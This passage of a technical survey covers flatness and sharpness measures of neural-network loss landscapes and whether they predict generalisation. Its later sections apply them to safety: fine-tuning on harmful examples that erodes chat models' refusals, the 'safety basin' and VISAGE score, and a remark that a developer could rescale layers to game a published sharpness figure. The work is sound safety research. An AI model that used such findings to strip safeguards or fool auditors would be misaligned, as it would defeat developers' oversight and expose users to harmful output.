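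Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small image classifier in 16 ways, nine times each, then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. After the rescaling, the ordinary Hessian measures correlated very weakly with generalisation error.

The objection applies to numbers that summarise the Hessian or the Fisher matrix without reference to a particular weight change, but not to the quadratic formula itself. Raising w₁ by 1% changes the product to 1.01 at both points. At (1, 1), this is a step of 0.01 along a curvature of 1, and at (10, 0.1), it is a step of 0.1 along a curvature of 0.01. Half the curvature times the squared step is 0.00005 in both cases. A measure that starts from the actual weight change, such as Springer and colleagues' overlap score,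 is less vulnerable to the objection, though that score fails under LoRA.

### Measures that survive rescaling

The best-known reply is adaptive sharpness, which *ASAM* (2021) introduced together with a training method that minimises it. It looks for the worst rise in loss when each weight may change only in proportion to its own size:

max L(w + δ) − L(w), subject to Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

With ρ = 0.1, a weight of 10 may move by up to 1, and a weight of 0.1 by up to 0.01. If we rescale the weights without changing the function, the permitted changes rescale with them, so the search covers the same set of functions as before. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that at a minimum, when ρ is small, adaptive sharpness is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of a matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight example,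 all four entries are 1 at both points, so the top eigenvalue is 2 at both.

This covers every symmetry that consists of multiplying individual weights by positive numbers. Andriushchenko and colleagues check the main ones in two families of image models, including the rescalings around normalisation layers. (Whether adaptive sharpness then predicts test error is another matter, and they mostly found that it doesn't.)

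Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Multiplying the last layer by 2 makes the model more confident without changing which answer it ranks first. In the toy model where one weight w sets the log-odds of refusal, the adaptive curvature at refusal rate p is w²p(1 − p). That is 0.43 at a 90% refusal rate, 0.21 at 99% and 0.05 at 99.9%, so the model looks flatter as it refuses more confidently. Andriushchenko and colleagues also try a version that first normalises the model's raw scores to a fixed spread. This makes models with different training losses easier to compare, but it may discard information useful for safety, since a wide margin in favour of refusal might be what keeps a model safe.

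Petzka and colleagues' own measure multiplies a layer's top eigenvalue by the squared norm of its weights. In the example, this gives w₁²w₂² = 1 for each layer at both points. In their image classifiers, the version that uses the trace correlated at 0.91 with generalisation error, and the random rescaling did not change it. Rescaling the weights around a single neuron instead of a whole layer can still change the measure, so they define a second one, wⱼᵀHwⱼ for the weights wⱼ of each neuron j, which neither kind of rescaling changes.

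In *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), Petzka, Kamp and colleagues prove that a measure of this kind, relative flatness, is linked to generalisation under certain conditions. *FAM* (2023) explains that the training data must be representative, and that the correct label must stay the same when the network's internal features change slightly. The second condition may not hold for refusal, because a harmless request and a harmful one can differ by a single word.

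In theory, rescaling doesn't change the local learning coefficient either, since its true value is ½ at every minimum of the two-weight loss, but it may change the usual estimate. At the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for the Pythia models, the estimator's quadratic formula gives about 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), because the estimator includes a pull towards the starting weights.

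### A metric that transforms with the Hessian

The argument about coordinates needs a different answer, which Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) give in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. They start from the fact that curvature is a rise in loss per squared unit of distance, so someone has to choose the unit. A metric G is the matrix that turns a weight change Δθ into a length, through length² = ΔθᵀGΔθ. For ordinary distance, G is the identity matrix, so people leave it out of their formulas and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates.

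Kristiadi and colleagues put it back by replacing H with

E = G⁻¹H.

Substituting θ = 10η raises both H and G from 1 to 100 but leaves E at 1. At a minimum of the loss, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of E are the same in every coordinate system.

They explicitly leave symmetries to future work, and the example shows why those are a separate problem. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinate system. With ordinary distance, the top eigenvalue of E is still 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. If G instead has 1/w₁² and 1/w₂² on its diagonal, the top eigenvalue is 2 at both points, and this measure is the same as adaptive sharpness.

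Any metric makes sharpness invariant to a change of coordinates if one converts the metric correctly. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore argue that invariance alone is no reason to prefer the Fisher matrix, which others had proposed as the metric. They add that in networks with more weights than they need, the Fisher matrix assigns zero length to some weight changes and needs a correction. They suggest that in practice the optimiser implies the metric. Plain gradient descent implies ordinary distance. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, implies a different metric because it divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Measured this way, the minima that Adam found were much sharper than those found by stochastic gradient descent.

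### Symmetries inside attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have symmetries that no rescaling of single weights can produce. In an attention head, the query and key matrices together determine which earlier tokens the head reads from, and only their product matters. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix A therefore changes nothing if the key matrix is adjusted to compensate. In a head of width 64, A has 4,096 free numbers, whereas rescaling a layer has one. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on, have the same symmetry. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that these symmetries are why existing sharpness measures work poorly for transformers.

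A small extension of the two-weight example shows the problem. Let the loss be ½(g₁k₁ + g₂k₂ − 1)², where g is a row of the query matrix and k is a row of the key matrix. All three settings in this table are related by an invertible A and give an output of 1.

| g | k | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1 |
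| (11, −10) | (1, 1) | 223 | 442 |

In the last row, two large contributions, 11 and −10, nearly cancel. Adaptive sharpness lets each weight change by a percentage of its size, so even small percentage changes can shift the sum a lot. Making the contributions larger while keeping their sum fixed can make adaptive sharpness arbitrarily large, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies here too.

Many recent language models have less of this freedom than the original transformer. They use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, and A has to be compatible with every rotation. In a head of width 128, this requirement cuts the free numbers for queries and keys from 16,384 to 128. The value and output matrices still have all 16,384.

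da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent settings as a single point. It ignores movement along the symmetry, measures length by a rule that the symmetry can't alter, and follows the shortest curved paths under that rule instead of straight lines. In the two-weight example with a radius of 0.1, adaptive sharpness multiplies each weight by 1.071, and the product reaches 1.146. The geodesic multiplies each weight by e^0.0707 = 1.073, and the product reaches 1.152. Both results are the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). When da Silva and colleagues removed the two ingredients in turn on a set of fine-tuned language models, the length rule proved much more important than the curved paths.

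The method needs only gradients and takes little more compute than adaptive sharpness. Its measure correlated with generalisation where adaptive sharpness did not, but the sign of the correlation changed from task to task, which da Silva and colleagues say limits its use for prediction. They also warn that removing some other symmetries may take too much compute or be impossible. For attention, at least, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) builds on a companion paper that completely characterises the symmetries of individual heads.

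LoRA has the same symmetry, since only the product LRᵀ of its two thin matrices matters. Training usually starts with L at zero. Adaptive sharpness doesn't perturb zero weights, so it would be exactly zero for a fresh adapter, whatever the underlying model. Geodesic sharpness assumes full-rank matrices, and a zero L doesn't have full rank. Computing curvature on the merged matrix W + LRᵀ avoids both problems.

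| Measure | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | Covers | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | Reordering of neurons | Rescaling, attention, coordinates |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 | Rescaling of any weights | Attention, LoRA, output scale |
| Norm² × eigenvalue, per layer | 1 | 1 | Rescaling of whole layers | Rescaling of single neurons, attention |
| E with ordinary distance | 2 | 100.01 | Change of coordinates | Rescaling, attention |
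| Geodesic sharpness | 2 | 2 | Rescaling, attention, trained LoRA factors | Fresh LoRA factors, output scale |

The values for adaptive and geodesic sharpness are the curvatures implied by a small radius. Reordering neurons doesn't change sharpness because it only shuffles the rows and columns of the Hessian. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) lists reordering and neuron-wise rescaling as the two basic symmetries of a network with one hidden layer, and attributes some of the loss surface's flat directions to how we parameterize the network rather than to the function it computes.

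### From generalisation to fragility

Dinh and colleagues' argument works because generalisation depends only on the function a network computes. Two networks with the same outputs have the same test error, so a sharpness value that differs between them can't determine that error. But fine-tuning acts on the weights, and two networks with the same outputs can respond to it very differently. The following is a deduction from toy examples, not a published result.

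If the target in the two-weight example changes from 1 to 1.1, both networks have the same error, 0.1, but one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 changes their outputs by different amounts. At (1, 1), each weight rises by 0.0001 and the product by 0.0002. At (10, 0.1), w₂ rises by 0.001, w₁ hardly moves, and the product rises by 0.01, which is 50 times as much. For a small step, the change in the product is the learning rate times the error times w₁² + w₂², and w₁² + w₂² is the top eigenvalue at the original minimum. So although this eigenvalue was meaningless for generalisation, it correctly predicts how much more the second network's output changes. In an appendix, Dinh and colleagues prove more generally that rescaling can make the gradient of any non-constant loss arbitrarily large, and they use this to argue against a theory of generalisation that assumes bounded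 gradients.

Gradient descent barely evens out a lopsided network. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives a short proof that the gradient has no component along a symmetry of the loss. In a small attention model, the measured share of the gradient along the symmetry was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 0.35 along a random direction. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, at 0 for one network and 99.99 for the other.

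The optimiser changes the size of the effect. Adam's first steps are roughly equal for every weight, whatever the size of the gradient. If both weights rise by 0.001, the product rises by 0.002 at (1, 1) and by 0.0101 at (10, 0.1), a ratio of about 5. The Adafactor optimiser can scale its steps to the size of the weights. Raising both weights by 0.1% then raises the product by 0.2% at both points. The two networks therefore differ in fragility by a factor of 50, 5 or 1, depending on the optimiser. Adaptive sharpness rates them equal, which is right only when the steps scale with the weights.

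The ratios assume that both users choose the same learning rate. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the top eigenvalue. This limit is 1 for the first network and 0.02 for the second. Tuning the learning rate to each network would remove most of the 50-fold gap.

For safety, we want to know how much refusals change while the model learns a new task, and the speed at which the task output changes also doesn't measure that. Suppose a shared weight w feeds two outputs, a task output wu and a refusal output wv, both equal to 1. Fine-tuning trains only the task output, so v stays fixed. The three networks below compute the same two outputs. The right-hand columns show how much the refusal output changes per unit change in the task output at the start of training.

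| (w, u, v) | Top eigenvalue of either loss | Gradient descent | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 10, 10) | 100.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The second and third networks have equally sharp task losses and equally sharp refusal losses, but learning the task by gradient descent affects their refusals differently. The second network learns the task through u, which refusals don't use, so refusals barely change. The third learns it through the shared weight w, so refusals change fully along with the task output. Comparing the gradients of the two outputs would reveal this difference, but no top eigenvalue would. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help either, because refusals still change by the same amount relative to the task output.

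The scale of LoRA's starting factors poses the same problem in practice. While L is zero, doubling R doesn't change the model's outputs, but it makes the first step of plain gradient descent change the merged weights four times as much, and the first step of Adam twice as much. Curvature measured on the base model alone can't reflect the scale chosen for R.

A developer who had to publish a model's top eigenvalue could also cheat by rescaling the layers to lower it, without changing any of the model's answers. An auditor could require adaptive sharpness instead, but that would hide differences that matter when training with Adam.

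Researchers therefore have to specify the coordinates and optimiser for any fragility measure. Another researcher can check "the top eigenvalue for the merged weights, with distances scaled to Adam's steps" against a fine-tuning run, but not "a flat minimum", which specifies neither. Kalra and colleagues' critical sharpness meets this requirement because it is measured along the optimiser's next step.

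## Do flatter models generalise better?

The rescaling argument proves that a network's sharpness can't determine how well it generalises, but the two might still be correlated in the networks people train. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, longer than they have tested any other way of predicting a model's behaviour from its loss landscape. Early studies were encouraging, but most later ones, which used more models and stricter controls, were not.

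### The early evidence

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that training should search for flat minima because they are simple. If the loss hardly changes when a weight moves from 0.31 to 0.34, one can store the weight as 0.3, and models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better. Their training method, which searched for flat minima, gave the smallest gap between training and test performance on some two-class problems, according to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025).

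Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the idea to explain why networks trained with large batches, which make good use of parallel hardware, often did worse on test data. They trained each of six image and speech classifiers five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the largest rise in loss. The large-batch models were between 9 and 220 times as sharp, and their test accuracy was lower for all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They proposed that small batches give noisy gradients, and that this noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones.

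The increases in sharpness don't match the losses in accuracy well. The network for handwritten digits became 167 times sharper and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while one CIFAR-100 network became 9 times sharper and lost 3.1 points, though a digit classifier at 98% has little accuracy to lose.

A bigger problem is that the two groups also differed in everything else that depends on batch size. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) mentions that small-batch training moved the weights farther from their starting point. Large batches also mean fewer weight updates for the same amount of data. The large-batch models were both sharper and less accurate, but according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later researchers traced the accuracy gap to the number of updates and removed it completely by adjusting that number.

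### Ten thousand models

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven training settings at once to separate sharpness from such side effects. Using three values per setting gave 2,187 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. The team aimed to stop training every model at the same loss, then compared how well 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

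The main statistic was Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models to see whether the one that scores higher on a measure, such as sharpness, also has the larger generalisation gap. τ is the share of pairs for which this holds minus the share for which it doesn't, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Sharpness measures performed best overall, and the best of them reached 0.48, ordering 74% of pairs correctly. It is based on how large the worst-case weight change, scaled to the size of each weight, can be before training error exceeds 10%. The number of weights scored −0.18, and a theoretical bound based on the norms of the layers scored −0.54.

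Even a measure that detected only the network's depth would get a decent τ of 0.36, so Jiang and colleagues also computed τ within groups of models that differed in only one setting. As a baseline, they ranked the same models by the setting itself, in the order practitioners would expect (for example, that a larger learning rate generalises better).

| Setting varied | τ, best sharpness measure | τ, the setting itself |
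|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.59 |

On average, the training settings predicted which models would generalise better slightly more accurately than sharpness did. The comparison is a little unfair to sharpness, because each ordering in the right-hand column works for only one row. Sharpness also provided a little information that the settings did not. When any two of the settings were already known, the best sharpness measure removed at least 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two models would generalise better.

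*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to judging measures by their average performance. The team trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, ten times each, and dropped 300 runs that did not fit the training data well enough. They then paired combinations that differed in one setting and used 24 measures, some based on flatness, to predict which would generalise worse. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pairing in which it was wrong for every random seed. One flatness measure did well when the depth rose from three blocks to four, but could fail completely when the depth rose from four to five.

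Several measures were reliable across a large share of the pairings, so judging them by their worst case is harsh. But someone forecasting for one particular model can't tell whether it is among the pairings where the measure works. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

### Transformers and shifted data

Most of this evidence came from small convolutional networks trained on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test with transformers, larger datasets and fine-tuned models. They used adaptive sharpness, which is unaffected by rescaling individual weights, and compared only models with the same architecture and training data. They tested two claims. The strong one is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak one is that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too.

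They measured test error on ordinary test data and on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training data. For models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the shifted data included drawings and other renditions of the same objects. For each pool, the table gives τ between test error and worst-case adaptive sharpness at one small radius. A positive value means sharper models tended to do worse. "Normalised" means they first set the spread of the model's raw scores to a fixed value.

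| Models | Ordinary data | Shifted data | Ordinary, normalised | Shifted, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | −0.42 | −0.27 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 72 CLIP image models, most fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.04 | −0.39 |
| 50 BERT language models, fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.04 | −0.24 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | −0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

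Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 models for each CIFAR-10 pool and kept those with at most 1% training error. The shifted data are renditions for the first two rows, one part of the HANS test for BERT, and blurred or otherwise corrupted images for CIFAR-10. Most values are near zero or negative, and they concluded that none of the pools supported either claim.

Some other definitions did better. For the 56 ImageNet transformers, sharpness averaged over random perturbations, with normalised scores, gave a τ of 0.46 on ordinary data and between 0.31 and 0.44 on five shifted datasets. But on transformers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the same measure at the same radius gave −0.11. With this many definitions and radii, some combination will appear to predict generalisation in any pool of models, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use.

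Much of the pattern comes from the learning rate. Gradient descent is unstable in steep valleys when the learning rate is high, so high rates tend to produce flat models. Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed that adaptive sharpness falls as the learning rate rises, especially among models trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). When training from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, so flatness appears to help. In fine-tuning, a high rate can erase useful features learned earlier. CLIP learned its features from a dataset much larger than ImageNet, and models fine-tuned at low rates kept more of them. These models were sharper but more accurate on drawings.

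Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness and test error correlated strongly within groups of ResNets trained with the same augmentation. When they pooled the groups, the correlation was weak or reversed, because augmentation's effect on sharpness did not match its effect on test error.

Learning rate can't explain the BERT results, since those 50 models differed only in their random seeds. They had almost the same error on ordinary test sentences. HANS contains sentence pairs for which superficial cues, such as shared words, give the wrong answer, and on one kind of HANS sentence the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ for 50 models would fall between −0.2 and 0.2 about 96% of the time, and most of the correlations for worst-case sharpness are within that range. For average-case sharpness, τ reached −0.58 on one HANS task but was slightly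 positive on another.

A small example from the same work shows why no single definition could work everywhere. Take a linear model whose coefficients β are products of pairs of weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Average-case sharpness is 1 for β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while worst-case sharpness is 1 and 0.5, so the two measures disagree about which model is flatter. The average-case ranking is the useful one if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case ranking is if all of them do, so picking the right measure requires already knowing something about how many inputs matter.

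### Sharp models that do well

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects what function a network has learned. A function with intricate or tightly placed boundaries needs precise weights, whether or not it's the right function. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, varying the gap between the rings and training 100 networks at each spacing. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the networks were sharper when the rings were closer together. Networks that memorised random labels also became sharp, so sharpness alone couldn't show whether a network had memorised its data or correctly learned a tight boundary.

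They then trained image classifiers with several recipes, using ten random seeds and the same starting weights and data order for each recipe. The table shows results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. Despite the name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper model. Training accuracy is the reported test accuracy plus the reported gap.

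| Recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 4,971 |

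The flattest model did worst on nearly every measure, and the sharpest did best. Networks trained with augmentation and SAM also disagreed with each other less often, on 7% of test images compared with 28% for the baseline.

Some of the augmented models' extra sharpness may only reflect lower certainty. Like the toy model of refusal, a classifier looks flatter as it becomes more certain of the right answers, and the baseline fits its training data perfectly while the augmented models don't. Jiang and colleagues tried to stop every model at the same loss for this reason. The problem affects the SAM row less, since its training accuracy is also 100%, and relative flatness only doubled there.

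Some of the results favour flatness. On a harder image dataset, augmentation made a VGG network about 60 times sharper by one measure and lowered its test accuracy from 60.4% to 57.8%, possibly because training stopped too early. Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises. When the experimenters prevented the network from becoming flatter, it had more difficulty leaving the memorisation phase. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the flatness themselves.

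For language, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small, four-layer version of GPT-2 to predict which of 15 countries a name came from. SAM made the model about ten times sharper, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, without improving its accuracy. Augmentation made it 17 times sharper and raised accuracy from 87.6% to 88.8%. This is weak evidence about current language models, because a small name classifier is very different from a chat model. Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite work from 2023 that associates flatness with features that transfer better to new tasks, which is closer to what matters in fine-tuning.

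### Why SAM can help anyway

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, a training method that aims to lower both the loss and its sharpness. At each step, SAM computes the gradient, takes a small trial step uphill, computes the gradient again there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. It therefore works to lower the loss at a nearby point where the loss is higher, rather than at the current point. SAM often improves test accuracy, and people commonly cite this as evidence that flat models generalise better.

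These are separate claims. To test whether flatness predicts generalisation, one compares many finished models. To test whether SAM helps, one trains with and without it and keeps everything else the same. Here is a made-up example in which SAM works exactly as intended:

| Recipe | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 20% |
| Plain and SAM | 0.5 | 19% |
| Augmented | 10 | 10% |
| Augmented and SAM | 5 | 9% |

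SAM halves the sharpness and lowers the error by one point in both recipes. Yet in four of the six pairs of models, the sharper model has the lower error, so τ is −0.33. Someone who looked only at the four finished models would conclude that flatness hurts generalisation.

SAM may also work for some reason other than flatness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied this in two-layer networks small enough to prove results about. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They first asked whether all the flattest networks that fit the training data generalise, then trained networks with a version of SAM that uses one example at a time, which in theory favours a small trace.

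| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias, which is a constant added to a neuron's input, lets a network act as a lookup table. With d = 30, the dot product of a training example with itself is 30, and with any other input it is at most 28. A neuron that computes this dot product and subtracts 28 therefore responds only to that example. A network with one such neuron per example can memorise the training set, but it gives no useful answer for any new input. Wen and colleagues prove that such a network can be as flat as any network that fits the data, and that an equally flat network with zero test error exists, so flatness can't distinguish the two. Without biases,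 a neuron that responds to an input outputs zero for the opposite input, and vice versa, so each neuron responds to about half of all inputs and the lookup table is impossible.

The last row matters most for the argument about SAM. Some of the flattest solutions in that setting don't generalise, but SAM found one that does. Something about the path SAM takes must have led it to the good solution, but Wen and colleagues don't know what. The networks and task are tiny, but one example is enough to show that SAM's success doesn't prove that flatness causes generalisation.

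SAM's results with larger networks are also hard to attribute to flatness. In the ResNet experiment, SAM alone raised test accuracy by about 7 points but made the model sharper by all three measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the length of SAM's trial step. A very short step gave models that were flatter than the baseline and slightly more accurate (73.3%). A step 100 times as long gave the best accuracy, 83.5%, and much sharper models. Doubling that length made the models sharper still by two of the three measures and cut accuracy to 62.9%.

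Jiang and colleagues had already decided not to test measures by adding them to the training objective. If generalisation doesn't improve, the measure may still predict it, because the optimiser may have failed to lower the measure or ordinary training may already have been lowering it. An improvement doesn't establish that the measure is a predictor either.

### The same traps in safety research

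Any study that correlates sharpness with refusals should compare models trained at the same learning rate, or at least show that sharpness predicts refusals better than the learning rate alone. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates generally did more damage to refusals, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that larger learning rates produce flatter models. So if a researcher fine-tuned one chat model 100 times at different learning rates, the flatter models would refuse fewer harmful requests, even if changing the curvature at a fixed learning rate had no effect. This is a prediction from two separate findings, and it needs testing.

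A measurement that reveals the learning rate could be useful to an auditor who downloads a model without its training recipe, whether or not sharpness itself affects safety. But it would keep working only while people fine-tuned models in much the same way. A new optimiser, or a developer who used SAM, could break the link between sharpness and safety without changing how safe the models are.

Shifted data are a further problem because harmful requests and jailbreak prompts usually look nothing like the data in a harmless fine-tuning set. For the CLIP models, τ went from 0.20 on ordinary photographs to −0.51 on renditions such as drawings. A warning threshold chosen on the photographs would have flagged many of the models that performed best on the renditions. A geometric warning tuned on general helpfulness could likewise flag the models that refuse harmful requests most reliably, so developers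 would have to validate it on harmful requests and again on new kinds of attack.

The BERT models are probably the closest match to the safety problem. They shared a training recipe and performed similarly on the ordinary test, but differed widely in a behaviour that the test did not cover. Worst-case adaptive sharpness did not distinguish between them, as a useful warning measure would have to.

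SAM may still help protect safeguards. A developer could test this without measuring curvature by training the same safeguards with and without SAM, fine-tuning both models on the same data and counting how many harmful requests each still refuses.

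## Does a wide safe region around the weights predict safety after fine-tuning?

Curvature measures are based on a loss, so researchers must also show that the loss is related to refusals. A more direct approach is to change a safe model's weights at random, ask it harmful questions, and see how large the changes can get before it answers them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with four open chat models in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. The models kept refusing under quite large random changes, then abruptly stopped refusing as the changes grew. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals persist the "safety basin" and proposed a score based on it, VISAGE, meant to predict how unsafe a model will become after fine-tuning.

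### The shape of the basin

Peng and colleagues draw a random direction d from a normal distribution and scale each layer's part of it to the size of that layer's weights θᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖.

They then test the model with weights θ + αd̂, in 20 steps of α from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights have moved by 10% of their norm. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore doesn't affect the result, though rescaling single neurons still can.

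At each step the model answers the first 80 requests in AdvBench, and an answer counts as a successful attack if a program finds no stock refusal phrase in it. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, the attack success rate (ASR) stays near its starting value for small α and then rises abruptly. The basin kept its shape when Peng and colleagues replaced phrase matching with the classifier Llama Guard 2, and when they used the harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one.

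Phrase matching counts gibberish as compliance because it contains no refusals. At α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, Llama 2 produces only disconnected words, so the ASR there mostly reflects a broken model. But the model stays fluent when α is between about −0.4 and 0.4. At α = −0.25, it solves a simple sum and begins a readable tutorial on spreading computer viruses, so there is a range in which the model still works but no longer refuses. At α = 0.25, it refuses the virus request but gets the sum wrong.

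### From the basin to a score

VISAGE is the average safety margin along random directions:

VISAGE = E[100 − ASR(α)], for α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, using only points where ASR is below 100.

A higher score is supposed to mean a safer model after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues tried eight directions on Llama 2 and found that the average of three was close to the average of all eight, so they used three from then on.

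The condition at the end of the formula drops the points where every attack succeeds, so the score depends mostly on how reliably a model refuses within the safe region and very little on how wide that region is. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.4 on both sides and nothing beyond that, while another does the same up to only 0.05. Both score 100, whereas averaging over all points would give 80 and 10. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth within the basin and list width as a metric for future work.

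### Testing the forecast

To test the score, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two of the four models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, on harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. They updated all the weights and trained for five passes through the data. For the last row, they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones and trained for ten passes. The table gives ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests.

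| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score, 85.32 against 73.26, and it stayed slightly safer in every row. But the test compares only two models, so a random guess would have picked the safer one half the time. The gap after ten examples is 4 points, with a single figure for each model, while Fraser and colleagues once saw a 9-point spread from changing only the random seed. ASR before fine-tuning also ranks these two models correctly, and measuring it doesn't require changing the weights.

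The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. Llama 2 had the same VISAGE score before every run, but its ASR afterwards was 95.4% when the dataset had no safe examples and 0.2% when it included them. Peng and colleagues present VISAGE's lack of assumptions about the fine-tuning data as an advantage, but it also means that the score can't distinguish those two runs.

The score for Vicuna is probably wrong too. With the same default prompt, the model scores 73.26 in the table of fine-tuning results but 77.37 in a later table. An overview figure by Peng and colleagues gives two scores for each of four models, one from single random directions and one from pairs of directions. The single-direction scores match the later table, including 77.37 for Vicuna, which leaves 64.45, 68.87, 73.26 and 77.83 as the scores from pairs. Peng and colleagues say both methods rank the models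 identically, so 73.26 should belong to Llama 2. The most likely explanation is a copying error, in which case 85.32 should be compared with 77.37. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 12 points to 8.

Llama 3 offers a better test because a different group fine-tuned it. Its VISAGE score is higher than Llama 2's, both with Llama 2's system prompt (90.40 against 85.32) and with none (81.10 against 80.68). In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same two chat models on 1,000 examples, of which 900 came from a news classification task and 100 were harmful. Afterwards, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of new malicious instructions and Llama 3 to 73.6%. VISAGE predicts the opposite order. This result counts heavily against a score that is supposed to work for any fine-tuning data. It doesn't refute the score for the setting in which Peng and colleagues tested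 it, because Yang and colleagues used LoRA and different test questions.

### A score that moves while the weights stay fixed

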